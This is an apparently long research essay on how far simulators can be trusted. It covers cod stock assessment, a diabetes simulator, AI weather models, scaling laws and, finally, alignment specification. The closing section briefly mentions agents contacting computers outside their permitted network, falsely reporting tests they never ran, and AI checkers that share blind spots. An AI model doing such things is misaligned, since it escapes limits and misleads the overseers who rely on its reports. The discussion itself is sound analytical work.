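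Revised estimates in 1989 implied that the boats had been taking roughly twice the intended share, and that the catch limit should fall from 266,000 tonnes to about 125,000. The government set it at 235,000. Walters and Maguire (1996), in *Lessons for stock assessment from the northern cod collapse*, conclude that optimistic assessments can push catch limits too high, and that optimistic long-term forecasts can encourage an industry to build too many boats. How much the trawler data contributed to the collapse is less certain. *Did over-reliance on commercial catch rate data precipitate the collapse* warns that researchers had not checked every supposed lesson against the data, and re-examines the one about trawler data.

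People also misread the cause from the data. The standard analysis after the collapse indicated that an unusual number of cod had died naturally. Myers and Cadigan (1994), in *Was an increase in natural mortality responsible for the collapse*, traced this conclusion to an assumption that the survey's errors for different ages of fish were independent. But a survey ship that meets dense shoals can overcount fish of every age at once. An analyst who treats ten age groups as ten separate confirmations will believe the high count, and then mistake the next year's lower count for mass death.

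Others blamed a shortage of young fish. In *Why do fish stocks collapse?*, Myers, Hutchings and Barrowman (1997) looked for such a shortage in six collapsed Canadian cod populations and found none. They would almost certainly have detected a drop of 20%.

### Can anyone validate a model of nature?

The cod records fitted several explanations, at least for a while. In *Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences*, Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994) argue that the same problem affects every model of a natural system, so nobody can verify or validate one in the strict sense. They use "verify" to mean showing that a model is true, which requires much more than checking that a computer has solved its equations.

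Oreskes and colleagues start from the fact that natural systems are open. A modeller never knows all the inputs, often measures them at a different scale from the one the model uses, and has to fill the gaps with assumptions. If a prediction fails, the fault may lie in the main theory or in any of these assumptions. Even when a prediction matches observations, a different model might have produced the same output, or two errors might have cancelled out unnoticed. Concluding from the match that the model is true is a logical fallacy, since false premises can have true consequences. Matches can only confirm a model to some degree, so Oreskes and colleagues think models are mainly useful for guiding further study.

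The hydrologist Chin-Fu Tsang proposed the more modest standard of validating a model for a particular process, site or range of conditions. Oreskes and colleagues reply that even then, the observations fit more than one model and someone has to decide how much error is acceptable. Rykiel (1996) found a similar disagreement in ecology, where ecologists called validation essential in some papers and impossible in others. Weisberg argues in *Validating Idealized Models* that theorists often don't intend their models to be truthful descriptions, so a theory about confirming truths is the wrong tool for judging them.

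The argument of Oreskes and colleagues is logically sound but too broad. They accept that no general statement about the natural world can be certain, which covers Newton's laws as well as a model of groundwater, so the argument can't explain why anyone should trust one more than the other. Tsang's standard can explain this, and Euro NCAP already applies it in practice. The organisation checks only whether a crash model's error stays within a published limit, not whether the model is true. Someone has to choose that limit, but regulators routinely make such choices.

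The more damaging evidence is in one of the paper's endnotes. A review covered five studies in which hydrologists took groundwater models that had matched past data and compared their forecasts with what happened next. None of the models had predicted the future accurately. Some modellers had misunderstood the system, others had failed to foresee a change in it, and several had tuned their models on records too short to show the range of natural conditions. Track records differ between fields, however. Oreskes and colleagues expected their conclusion to hold for many biological models too, but one of those has done rather well.

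### Three hundred virtual patients

People with type 1 diabetes make too little insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose, so they have to take it, and too much can be as dangerous as too little. An artificial pancreas is a glucose sensor and an insulin pump joined by a program that decides the dose. Developers used to test these programs on animals before trying them on people. In 2008 the US Food and Drug Administration accepted a computer model from the universities of Virginia and Padova as a substitute for the animal trials, according to *In Silico Clinical Trials in Drug Development*.

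The model divides the body into compartments and keeps track of the glucose in each. For the blood and the organs that exchange glucose with it quickly, the equation is

$$\frac{dG_p}{dt} = P + R - U - E - k_1 G_p + k_2 G_t$$

Here $G_p$ is the glucose in this compartment and $G_t$ is the glucose in slower tissues such as muscle. The liver adds glucose at rate $P$ and the gut at rate $R$. The brain and some other organs use it at rate $U$, and the kidneys remove it at rate $E$. The last two terms describe the exchange with the slower tissues. Like the cod equation, this one only tracks what enters and leaves. It follows from the conservation of mass, and every flow in it needs a fitted formula.

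The equations for glucose and cod are of the same kind, but their results differed greatly, mainly because of what people could measure. A blood test measures only the total glucose. If glucose rises by 2 units a minute, the gut might be adding 5 while the tissues remove 3, or the gut might be adding 4 and the liver 2 while the tissues remove 4. Both explanations fit the test, which is the problem Oreskes and colleagues describe. Researchers got round it with tracers, glucose molecules carrying a chemical label. They put one label in a meal and infused others into the blood to separate the glucose that came from food from the glucose the liver released. Fisheries scientists had no equally precise way to measure how many cod died unseen.

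The simulator has 300 virtual patients: 100 adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children. Its developers drew each patient's characteristics from distributions meant to match the variety among real patients, and added realistic sensor and pump errors. According to *Diabetes Technology*, simulating a day of treatment takes less than two seconds. At that speed, a single processor could simulate a month of treatment for all 300 patients, nearly 25 years of patient time in total, in about five hours.

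The time saved in development is smaller. The simulator replaced the animal stage and let developers discard bad designs early, but it did not shorten human trials. *Diabetes Technology* states that good results in the simulator do not guarantee good results in people. The simulator can test extreme situations, check that a program is stable and rule out poor treatments.

Even the accepted version had been tested over only a narrow range. *Cross-fusion of digital twins and artificial intelligence in diabetes* explains that in the 2008 and 2013 versions, the same meal produced the same glucose curve at breakfast, lunch and dinner. Real people's sensitivity to insulin changes during the day, and many people's glucose rises around dawn. The 2017 version added both effects, fitted to new tracer experiments, and its daily curves closely matched readings from real glucose monitors. *In Silico Head-to-Head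 Comparison of Insulin Glargine 300 U/mL and Insulin Degludec* says this extended the simulator's "domain of validity" from single meals to several. *Towards the Integration of an Islet-Based Biosensor in Closed-Loop Therapies* still used a version without the daily changes, and warned that this could limit what its simulations of several meals showed.

The regulator's decision looks reasonable despite this gap. The simulator could be an imperfect copy of a person as long as it was a better guide than animal tests, and the next step was a supervised trial in which a bad dose would show up within hours.

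### Weather models that learned from the past

Conventional weather forecasts come from solving the equations of air motion, heat and moisture. Learned weather models are neural networks that make forecasts without these equations. They take in the state of the atmosphere and output its state six or twelve hours later, and forecasters feed each output back in to look further ahead. Developers train each network by adjusting it until its outputs match decades of past weather.

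These models now beat the best physics-based forecasts on most standard scores, and run thousands of times faster. One of the strongest results is for tropical cyclones (hurricanes and typhoons). *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (Alet, Andersson and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google model trained on decades of global weather and nearly 5,000 past storms. For storms in 2023 and 2024, its five-day forecasts of position were wrong by 230 km on average, against 370 km for the leading physics-based system. Its three-day forecasts of wind speed beat those of a specialised US hurricane model by 3.75 knots, about as much as conventional models had improved in ten years. These were real predictions, because the developers retrained the model before each test year using only earlier data. The model has also produced public forecasts in real time since June 2025.

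A good simulator therefore does not need a known law inside it, but physics helped to produce the training data. Most of the models learned from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. The centre ran a physics-based model and adjusted it to fit the available observations. The model's equations filled in the gaps, such as the wind at heights and places over the ocean where nobody measured it in 1979. Most learned models also still start each forecast from conditions that a physics-based system has estimated.

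### Storms stronger than any in the training data

An ordinary score doesn't show whether a model has learned how storms work or only what past storms looked like. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues tested this in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2025) by leaving the strongest storms out of the training data.

They trained FourCastNet, an early learned model that takes relatively little compute to train, on data from 1979 to 2015. Stronger cyclones have lower air pressure at their centres, so they filtered out strong storms by removing every sample in which the pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals. This removed a quarter of the data and roughly all cyclones of Category 3 and above. For comparison, they trained one version on all the data and another with a random quarter removed but all the strong storms kept. Two more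 versions each left out the strong storms of only one region, either the western Pacific or the North Atlantic. They trained each of the five versions five times from different random starting points, making 25 models.

They then tested the models on forecasts of 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023, all with pressures below 970 hectopascals. The versions trained on strong storms did fairly well, though they tended to underestimate the storms' strength. The version trained without any strong storms forecast pressures that barely fell below 980 hectopascals. When a forecast began with a storm already stronger than any in its training data, this version predicted that the storm would weaken. It forecast Hurricane Lee in 2023 as a Category 3 storm instead of a Category 5, and its output gave no sign of the error.

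All three versions scored about the same on ordinary weather and weaker cyclones, so a forecaster who looked only at those scores could not have told which model would miss the worst storms. The random removal shows that the cause of the misses was not simply a smaller training set.

Removing strong storms in only one ocean from the training data did much less harm. Models could apply some of what they had learned from the other ocean, and for 3 of 13 western Pacific storms, the version trained without strong western Pacific cyclones did about as well as the version trained on everything. But deep low-pressure systems outside the tropics, though plentiful in the training data, did not help, apparently because different physics drives them.

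*Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in a real disaster. In April 2024, 60 mm of rain fell around Dubai in 12 hours. The most in the models' training data for that area was 33 mm, yet two learned models forecast more than 50 mm five days ahead. A third forecast less than 33 mm. The analysis suggests that the two successful models had learned from similar storms elsewhere in the northern hemisphere, which had brought as much rain or more. It found no evidence that they had extrapolated from weaker rain near Dubai.

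### The dispute over record-breaking weather

Removing storms is an artificial test, so other researchers have looked at real record-breaking weather. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) collected every case in 2020 where the temperature or wind at a place on land broke that place's 1979–2017 record for the month. Heat alone accounted for 162,751 cases, many of them at neighbouring points in the same heatwave. Most of the learned models predicted temperature better overall than the European centre's physics-based forecast, but did worse on the records. The further the weather went past the old record, the more these models underestimated it.

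Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, reply that the comparison was unfair because Zhang's team tested models that give a single forecast and were trained to minimise squared error. Such a model does best by forecasting the average of the possible outcomes. If 36°C and 40°C are equally likely, it should forecast 38°C, even though it has learned that 40°C is possible. One run of a physics-based model will give something like 36°C or 40°C, and will look very accurate when it gives 40°C and 40°C occurs. *Beyond the record* (2026) makes the same objection.

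Wessel and colleagues therefore compared models that produce many possible forecasts. Between 39% and 45% of heat records in 2022 were hotter than all 50 of the physics-based system's forecasts. For the better of two learned models, the figure was 9–17%. A simple statistical correction lowered the physics-based system's figure to 9–16%, although the learned models still did better on stricter scores.

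The size of the learned models' advantage also depended on which data were treated as the truth. Two standard reconstructions of the 2022 weather contained 622,799 and 795,818 heat records, but agreed on only 317,268 of them. The learned models clearly beat the physics-based system when scored against one reconstruction, but the result was mixed with the other. When scored against 5,778 weather stations, they won by a smaller margin, missing about half the records while the physics-based system missed 62–63%.

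The reply is convincing about how to score forecasts, but it doesn't fully refute Zhang's result. That result held when the team looked instead at cases where the forecast itself broke the record, and averaging alone does not easily explain that. Wessel and colleagues, who studied one variable in one year, also accept that learned models may still be limited in how far they can extrapolate.

The two sides may disagree less than their titles suggest. A record July temperature in Brussels can be ordinary in Seville, so a model can forecast it using what it learned elsewhere. Sun's team removed strong cyclones across the whole tropics from the training data, which left the model nothing similar to learn from. Success on local records is therefore weak evidence that a model can forecast an event with no precedent anywhere.

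Newer learned models have improved on cyclones too. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, found that the best learned model located storms better than the physics-based system for about 90% of 41 cyclones in 2025, but still tended to underestimate peak winds. Alet and colleagues largely corrected this underestimate by training on records of real cyclones, and say that their results challenge the view that machine learning does badly on extremes. The results do challenge that view for extremes of a kind already in the records, but they don't show that learned models can forecast other kinds.

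### What the successes had in common

| Simulator | Measurements | How soon an error shows | Tested range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Millennium Bridge | Little on how crowds react to sideways sway | Within minutes, but with the public on the bridge | The opening crowd was outside it |
| Northern cod | Yearly surveys and misleading catch rates | After several years | The shrinking stock moved out of it |
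| Diabetes simulator | Repeated blood samples with tracers | Within hours | Single meals at first, later whole days |
| Learned weather models | About 54,000 snapshots of the globe for FourCastNet | Within days | Most weather, but not storms stronger than any on record |

The diabetes simulator and the weather models had plentiful measurements of the right things and quick feedback, and they did well where people used them inside the tested range. None of this requires a complete theory. The cod assessments had decades of data, but the data were least reliable for the present stock, and better estimates arrived only after the boats had taken the fish. Feedback on the Millennium Bridge came almost at once, but nobody had sought it before opening day.

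Quick feedback also makes research easier to automate. *AIFS-TC* (Allen, Bruinsma and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5, a language model, designed and built a correction for a learned model's cyclone winds in a few hours, with a handful of prompts from one scientist. The result was competitive with the best operational forecasts. The scientist and the language model could score each attempt against records of past storms, so they didn't have to wait for a new hurricane season to see whether an idea worked.

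Laws matter most outside the tested range. The equations of air motion still hold when a storm breaks the record, though the fitted parts of a physics-based model may fail there. Someone who has only data, such as records of an AI system's past behaviour, can at least copy Sun's experiment by hiding the most extreme cases, training the simulator on the rest, and checking whether it predicts the hidden ones. Fisheries scientists can do something similar by leaving out the latest years and comparing the resulting assessment with what they know now. If the simulator fails, researchers have found a limit without waiting for a disaster. If it passes, they know it can predict the worst case on record from milder ones, but they have no data to test it on anything worse.

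## Apply the checks to neural-network training

Learned weather models forecast well without relying on a known law. In neural-network training, by contrast, people know the governing equation exactly but still can't predict much of the result.

A neural network is a long calculation that depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights. To train one, developers choose a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are on the training data, and lower it by repeating one step:

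$$\theta(t+1) = \theta(t) - \eta\nabla L(\theta(t))$$

Here $\theta(t)$ is the full list of weights after $t$ steps and $L$ is the loss. The gradient, $\nabla L$, lists how steeply the loss would rise if each weight increased slightly, so the step moves each weight in the direction that lowers the loss. The learning rate, $\eta$, scales the size of the step. Real training programs add refinements, such as estimating the gradient from a small batch of data, but developers wrote those rules too, so they know them just as exactly.

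*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) points out that researchers who study other complex systems often have to infer the equations from observations. In deep learning, researchers already know the equations and can record every weight, so the obstacle is the complexity of training rather than difficulty observing it. *Thoughts on learning mechanics*, by a researcher in the field, adds that physicists usually found special cases first and the general law later, while in deep learning the most basic law came first.

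Recording everything is even practical, though expensive. Marin, an open research project, published a language model called *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens* along with its training details. The model has 6.7 billion weights and took 53,131 steps to train, so storing all the weights after every step would take about 1.4 petabytes.

A training run is already a calculation, so it needs no separate simulator. But this also removes the usual advantage of simulation. Carmakers simulate crashes because a simulated crash is cheaper and safer than a real one. Following the training equation step by step takes as much computation as training and produces the real network, so a useful prediction has to skip most of the steps.

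People can't answer most questions about a network's behaviour just by looking at its weights, even once training is finished. A crash code calculates the acceleration of the dummy's head directly, but training produces 6.7 billion numbers, none of which is a measure of honesty or skill at arithmetic. People have to give the network inputs and see what it does. Marin's model recognises 128,256 tokens (words or pieces of words), so there are about $10^{511}$ possible inputs of just 100 tokens.

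### A network with two weights

Some networks are simple enough to solve on paper. Take one that multiplies its input $x$ by a weight $a$ and then by a weight $b$, so that its output is $f(x) = abx$. The correct output is $sx$, where $s$ is the strength of the pattern in the data. If the inputs have an average square of 1, the loss is

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}(s - ab)^2$$

If the steps are very small, we can treat training as continuous, with time $t$ now meaning the number of steps multiplied by $\eta$. Each weight then moves down its own slope:

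$$\frac{da}{dt} = b(s - ab), \qquad \frac{db}{dt} = a(s - ab)$$

The network's output depends only on the product $u = ab$, which changes at the rate $(a^2 + b^2)(s - u)$. If $a$ and $b$ start equal, they stay equal, so $a^2 + b^2 = 2u$ and

$$\frac{du}{dt} = 2u(s - u), \qquad t_{\text{half}} = \frac{1}{2s}\ln\left(\frac{s}{u_0} - 1\right)$$

where $u_0$ is the starting value of $u$ and $t_{\text{half}}$ is the time at which $u$ reaches half of $s$. Starting from 0.001, that takes until about 3.5 for a pattern of strength 1 and about 6.2 for a pattern of strength 0.5. Learning starts slowly because the slope for each weight is proportional to the other weight, and both are tiny. It then speeds up as they grow, and it speeds up sooner for stronger patterns.

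Now give a network three such pairs of weights, each with its own pattern to learn:

| Strength of pattern | Learned by $t=2$ | By $t=5$ | By $t=10$ | By $t=25$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 1% | 23% | 98% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 1% | 3% | 7% | 60% |

By $t = 10$ the total loss has fallen by more than 99%, but the network has barely begun to learn the weakest pattern. Someone watching only the loss would think training was over.

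Simon and colleagues trace the general version of this result to work by Andrew Saxe and others in 2014, on networks with many layers but no nonlinear parts. Real networks also often learn simpler functions before more complex ones. But the solution only covers networks without nonlinear parts, which can only multiply their inputs by weights and add the results, however many layers they have. It also assumes tiny training steps, suitable starting weights and patterns that don't interfere with one another. Most importantly, it requires a list of the patterns and their strengths, which nobody has for the text of the internet.

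### The limit on step size

Real steps are not tiny, and steps that are too large can make training unstable. Suppose that the loss near its lowest point is a simple valley, $L = \tfrac{1}{2}Sx^2$, where $x$ is the distance from the bottom and $S$ is the curvature, or how sharply the sides bend upwards. One training step gives

$$x_{t+1} = (1 - \eta S)\,x_t$$

With a learning rate of 0.01 and a curvature of 190, each step multiplies the weight's distance from the bottom of the valley by −0.9, so the weight jumps from side to side but gets closer to the bottom. At a curvature of 210 the factor is −1.1, and after 50 steps the weight is more than 100 times further away than when it started. The limit on the curvature is $S = 2/\eta$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate, or 200 in this example.

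Training can succeed even when it repeatedly crosses the limit, contrary to the traditional conclusion that it must stay below. In *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024) trained an image network with a learning rate of 0.01, for which the limit is 200. The network's sharpness, the largest curvature in any direction, climbed to 200 by about step 2,900. The weights began to swing back and forth, and the loss rose. Then the sharpness dropped below 200 and the swings died down. This cycle repeated, with the sharpness staying near 200 while the loss fell over the long run.

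The simple valley leaves out how curvature changes from place to place. When the weights swing across a steep valley, the average slope over the swings pushes them towards a less steep part. Cohen and colleagues averaged out the swings and derived an equation for the smooth path that remains. The equation accurately predicted the long-term loss curves of several kinds of practical network.

That is a success for theory, and the limit of $2/\eta$ follows from the training rule alone. But the equation for the smooth path covers only training that uses all the data at every step, which developers of large models don't do. However, researchers have seen similar swings in training with small batches. Nobody can yet explain quantitatively why sharpness rises in realistic networks.

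### Moving settings from small models to large ones

Developers have to choose the learning rate and many other settings before training starts, and trying hundreds of combinations on their largest model would take too much compute. With the usual setup, the best learning rate falls as a network gets wider, which means having more units in each layer. Maximal update parametrisation, or µP, rescales each layer's starting weights and learning rate so that one training step changes the network's internal signals by about the same amount at any width. Developers can then find the best learning rate on a small network and reuse it on a large one.

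Simon and colleagues compare this with the Reynolds number, which lets an engineer predict whether a flow will be turbulent without solving for the flow.

µP handles width, but longer training also calls for a lower learning rate. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) divides the rate by the cube root of the increase in training length. After this correction, runs of three different lengths all did best at a rate near 0.02. Eight times as much training therefore means half the rate. Marin's recipe gives 54% for the same change, and a formula fitted by Zhou, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, gives 48%.

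µP works better in practice than its theory explains. *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (2025) gives the first proof that the best learning rate approaches a constant as width grows, but only for linear networks. *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (Kosson, Welborn and colleagues, 2025) found that µP's assumptions hold only briefly at the start of practical training. For the rest of the run, weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step, keeps the updates stable. *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (2026) also notes that µP works well although its assumptions fail, and calls for better ways to measure how well settings transfer.

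Zhou and colleagues compared µP with a formula they had fitted to the best learning rates in their small runs, with an $R^2$ of 0.96 (a perfect fit is 1). They then trained models with 4 billion and 12 billion weights on 500 billion tokens. At both sizes, the models that used the fitted formula did better on general-knowledge tests. The comparison was slightly uneven because the formula drew on four sizes of small model and the µP search on only one. Still, a developer is safer treating µP as a well-tested rule of thumb than as a law that will hold at any size.

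### Predicting the loss

Developers can predict the loss of a large model surprisingly well from small ones. The usual formula is

$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

where $N$ is the number of weights, $D$ is the amount of training data, and researchers fit the other five numbers to small runs. If $\alpha$ is 0.3, ten times as many weights halve the second term. This is called a scaling law, but it resembles Kepler's laws of planetary motion before Newton explained them. Simon and colleagues write that no theory can yet reliably predict the exponents for realistic networks.

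Marin ran one of the best tests of such a law. The team registered its forecast of the final loss, much as Euro NCAP requires of carmakers, before training a model with 25 billion weights on 600 billion tokens. The forecast was within 0.2% of the actual loss. The small runs it was based on used 1/300 as much computation as the large one. If the large run took 30 days, the small ones would have taken 2.4 hours on the same computers at the same efficiency.

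Such a law is easy to get wrong. In an influential 2020 study, Jared Kaplan's team concluded that developers should increase the number of weights much faster than the data. Jordan Hoffmann's team concluded in an equally well-known 2022 study that both should grow at the same rate. Developers who followed Kaplan's team trained their models on too little data. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) attribute much of the trouble with small models to poorly chosen settings. When they tried only 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each size, they couldn't find a usable law. With 64 they found a rough one, and with 256 an accurate one, even though their smallest models had 4 million weights and trained in under an hour on one processor.

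The fitting method can also introduce errors. Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, showed that a widely used method gives biased answers even on noise-free artificial data. On published data from Meta's Llama 3, the bias amounted to misallocating 6.5% of the training budget. This is a failure of verification, so anyone could have caught it without training a model.

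Small training runs can save years of work on some questions. Researchers spent years settling where to put normalisation layers, which keep a network's internal signals at a steady size. Lourie and colleagues later reached the accepted answer using small models. Because they already knew that answer, this is weaker evidence than Marin's forecast, but it suggests that some slow design debates could have been much shorter.

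### Predicting specific abilities

A low loss means that a model predicts text well on average. Users and safety teams want to know what the model can do, which is much harder to forecast than loss, even for the same models. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) examined how well Marin's models solve school maths problems. The largest model solved 25.9% of them. A standard scaling law fitted to models trained with at most a thousandth as much computation underestimated that score by 13 percentage points, or about half. Adding models trained with up to a tenth as much computation as the largest reduced the error by only one point.

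Small models score close to zero, so there is no trend to extend to larger ones. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and a model must get every step right. If it gets each step right half the time, it solves 0.1% of the problems. At 80% per step it solves 11%, and at 95% it solves 60%. Even if the model improves steadily at each step, its score on final answers stays near zero and then rises suddenly. Multiple-choice tests can hide progress too, because the score changes only when the right answer becomes more probable than every wrong one. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) therefore says that accurate forecasts need the probabilities of wrong answers as well as right ones.

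*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18. On the others, scores jumped suddenly, got worse with scale, rose and fell, or followed no clear trend. Results also depended on details of the set-up. Scores on a test of common sense improved cleanly in one project but rose and fell in another, which used fewer answer choices, among other differences. Lourie and colleagues note that both sets of results could share unknown biases and that better methods might overcome the problem.

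Some better methods already exist. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) predicted benchmark scores with an average error below 3 points for models trained with up to 6.7 times as much computation as those used in the fit. But it left out runs that scored less than 5 points above random guessing. The two findings are compatible because an ability is much easier to forecast once it has begun to appear.

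Van Adrichem and colleagues went further by making the tests easier. They showed models part of a worked solution, or let a stronger model influence the choice of each word, and varied the amount of help. In its simplest form, their law for the share of correct answers is

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_1 C + \beta_2 H + \beta_3)}}$$

where $C$ is the logarithm of the model's size or training computation, $H$ is the amount of help, and the three $\beta$s are fitted. More help acts much like a larger model, so small models with hints supply the missing trend. Setting $H$ to zero then gives a forecast for a large model without help. On the maths problems, this cut the error from 13 points to less than 3. Across several families of models and three sets of problems, the median error fell from 21 points to 4.3.

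Like the rocket engineers' bombs, this method lets researchers use a few tests to measure something that would otherwise happen too rarely to count. However, van Adrichem and colleagues tested it on models that already existed, and all three kinds of hint require either a correct solution or a stronger model. The method can forecast only abilities that someone has already identified and knows how to test.

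A forecaster can also work without a formula. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trains a neural network to predict how other networks will improve. Its average error on 66 tasks was about 2 points, against more than 3 for a standard curve. Like the learned weather models, it depends on the future resembling its training data. Changes in post-training, the further training that follows the main run, can break that resemblance. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) describes research showing that post-training produces large differences among models trained with similar amounts of computation.

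### The case for a learning mechanics

Simon and colleagues believe that these scattered results will grow into a theory, which they call learning mechanics. It would describe from first principles how training changes a network and make numerical predictions that experiments can test. Besides solvable examples, scaling laws and the theory of settings, they point to behaviour that many systems share. For instance, image generators with quite different designs can produce nearly identical pictures from the same random starting noise. If the details of a design matter so little, a simple explanation may exist.

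Some theorists also hope that large networks will prove easier to understand than small ones. Many suspect that a real network approximates an infinitely large one, just as a simulation with a fine mesh approximates the exact solution of its equations. That would explain why making models bigger usually helps. Nobody has proved this idea, and one good example of a benefit that only finite networks can have would refute it.

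Sceptics reply that researchers have looked for a theory of deep learning for decades without finding one. Simon and colleagues answer that large networks are recent, that many more people now study them, and that major sciences usually took several decades to develop. They concede that a theory of large language models will take a long time, but think partial theories are already useful. They add that AI systems may speed up the work, though they expect human experts to stay involved.

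*Quick paper review*, posted on the forum LessWrong, argues that the field has mostly explained facts that people already knew, and that developers could have found its main practical success, µP, by experiment or with simple toy models. Engineers told the reviewer that academic theories of this kind had not helped them with language models. The review seems too harsh, since Marin used a method derived from µP to set the learning rate for the models behind its successful forecast. But the reviewer is right that one useful rule gives little reason to predict a complete science.

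The reviewer's other objection, which matters more for safety, is that even a successful learning mechanics wouldn't identify the procedures a particular network has learned, so nobody could use it to audit that network. Simon and colleagues largely accept this. They compare learning mechanics to physics, the study of a network's internal mechanisms to biology, and the study of its behaviour to psychology, and expect all three to be necessary. An engineer judging a particular model would need to study its mechanisms and behaviour, and learning mechanics might help only indirectly, by putting those studies on firmer foundations.

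*Thoughts on learning mechanics* is sympathetic to the programme but reports no satisfying theory of data so far. That gap may be the hardest to fill. The loss in the training equation depends on the data, so a complete prediction of what a network learns must describe what there is to learn from the data. For a language model, that means describing much of what people have written.

### Averages and rare behaviour

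Learning mechanics aims to predict average behaviour accurately, not to guarantee anything about the worst case. This suits a developer who wants the lowest loss for a given budget. But safety often depends on something a model does very rarely, which can have almost no effect on the average.

Suppose the average loss is 2, and a dangerous habit changes the loss by 5 on one token in a million. The average then changes by 0.000005. An excellent forecast of the average loss might be off by 0.2%, or 0.004, which is 800 times that change. The forecast would therefore look equally good whether or not the model had the habit. The weakest pattern in the three-pair network was similarly hard to see in the loss, which had almost stopped falling long before the network learned that pattern.

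Researchers can learn more by breaking the average into parts. *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs* (2025) compares how quickly models improve on different subjects, varieties of English and kinds of risky behaviour, and finds that more computation affects them unevenly. Gaps between categories can therefore persist or widen even when the overall curve is smooth. But researchers can track a category only after someone has defined it and collected examples, and no comparable formula predicts a model's aims or when it will deceive people.

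Unlike most engineers, developers can run full-scale tests on exact copies of the finished system. But as with the F-1's test firings, a million tests without a failure would show only that the failure rate is probably below about three in a million for inputs like those tested. A model that answers 100 million such requests a day could still fail 300 times, and users will also send it requests that no tester thought to try.

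## Apply the checks to alignment

Before anyone runs a million tests of an AI system, they have to decide what counts as a failure. Crash engineers have a list of sensors with a limit for each. Alignment researchers have nothing as complete, and they disagree about whether such a list is possible.

### What should the system do?

Steven Byrnes makes the case against alignment qualifying in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* From 2015 to 2021 he worked at an engineering firm whose staff built missile guidance systems and a sensor for a probe that flies through the Sun's outer atmosphere. His colleagues knew exactly what each part had to do, such as output a measurement every so many milliseconds with noise and drift below stated limits. They chose laboratory tests that produced a lot of data, because any mismatch with their models might reveal an effect nobody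 had thought of. They couldn't try the solar sensor in real solar conditions beforehand, but it worked the first time.

Suppose someone wants an AI system to found and run a company as successfully as Jeff Bezos did. In 1994 nobody, including Bezos, could have written down how to run a cloud computing business, because none existed yet. An AI founder would be valuable for working out things that nobody knows how to do, which is also why nobody could specify its work in advance.

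Byrnes was replying to Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, who wanted the field to write hundreds of pages on how AI should behave in each application and how much error to accept. Byrnes thinks such a document would be a waste of time, but he still thinks AI needs high-reliability engineering, which he considers the bare minimum for anything that must work the first time in a new situation. The specification would presumably have to describe the system's motives, and he admits he doesn't know how to write such a specification.

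Several commenters on his essay thought he was asking for too much. One suggested specifying only the outcomes to avoid, as in the engineer Nancy Leveson's accident-prevention methods. For example, if lightning must never strike a device, engineers design to keep it from being outside during a thunderstorm, and they needn't specify everything else it does. Another commenter proposed using the law as a ready-made list of prohibitions.

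Ordinary safety engineering does work roughly this way. According to the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), engineers try to list every harm a system could cause, estimate how likely and severe each one is, and reduce the risk to a level society will tolerate. But they also define the environment the system will operate in, and their argument for its safety holds only in similar environments.

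Byrnes answers that a clever system will find loopholes in the letter of any list of prohibitions. If developers want it to follow the spirit of the list, one line saying "Don't do bad things" would work as well as 300 pages, because nobody knows how to make a system reliably follow either. This seems right about deception or abuse of power, which no instrument measures, but it is too pessimistic about harms that can be measured, as the thunderstorm can. Developers can check whether an agent (an AI system that carries out tasks on its own) has contacted a computer outside its permitted network, or reported running a test it never ran.

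Another commenter wanted to start with narrow tasks, such as getting a language model to resist certain kinds of attack 99.99% of the time. Byrnes compared this to engineering a car for a warm, dry indoor track. The car may work 99.99% of the time there but fail completely at high speed in cold rain. In his terms, such a car is reliable but not robust, and he thinks language models have much more reliability than robustness.

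A third idea was to build a reliable system from unreliable parts. A data centre would run many copies of a model, and some could check others. If three checkers each miss one dangerous action in 100, and their mistakes are independent, all three will miss only one in a million. But if they are copies of one model with the same blind spot, all three may miss the same one in 100.

In practice, researchers mostly use a substitute quantity. They give a model a fixed set of questions or tasks, have people or another model grade the results, and report the percentage graded as misaligned. They can compare this percentage between models. Like the Head Injury Criterion, it measures only the harms that its designers included.

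### The nearest thing to a law

Learning mechanics aims to describe average behaviour, so it can't yet predict a percentage like that. A few narrower results come closer, and the most law-like is a theorem in *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) about what one model picks up by imitating another.

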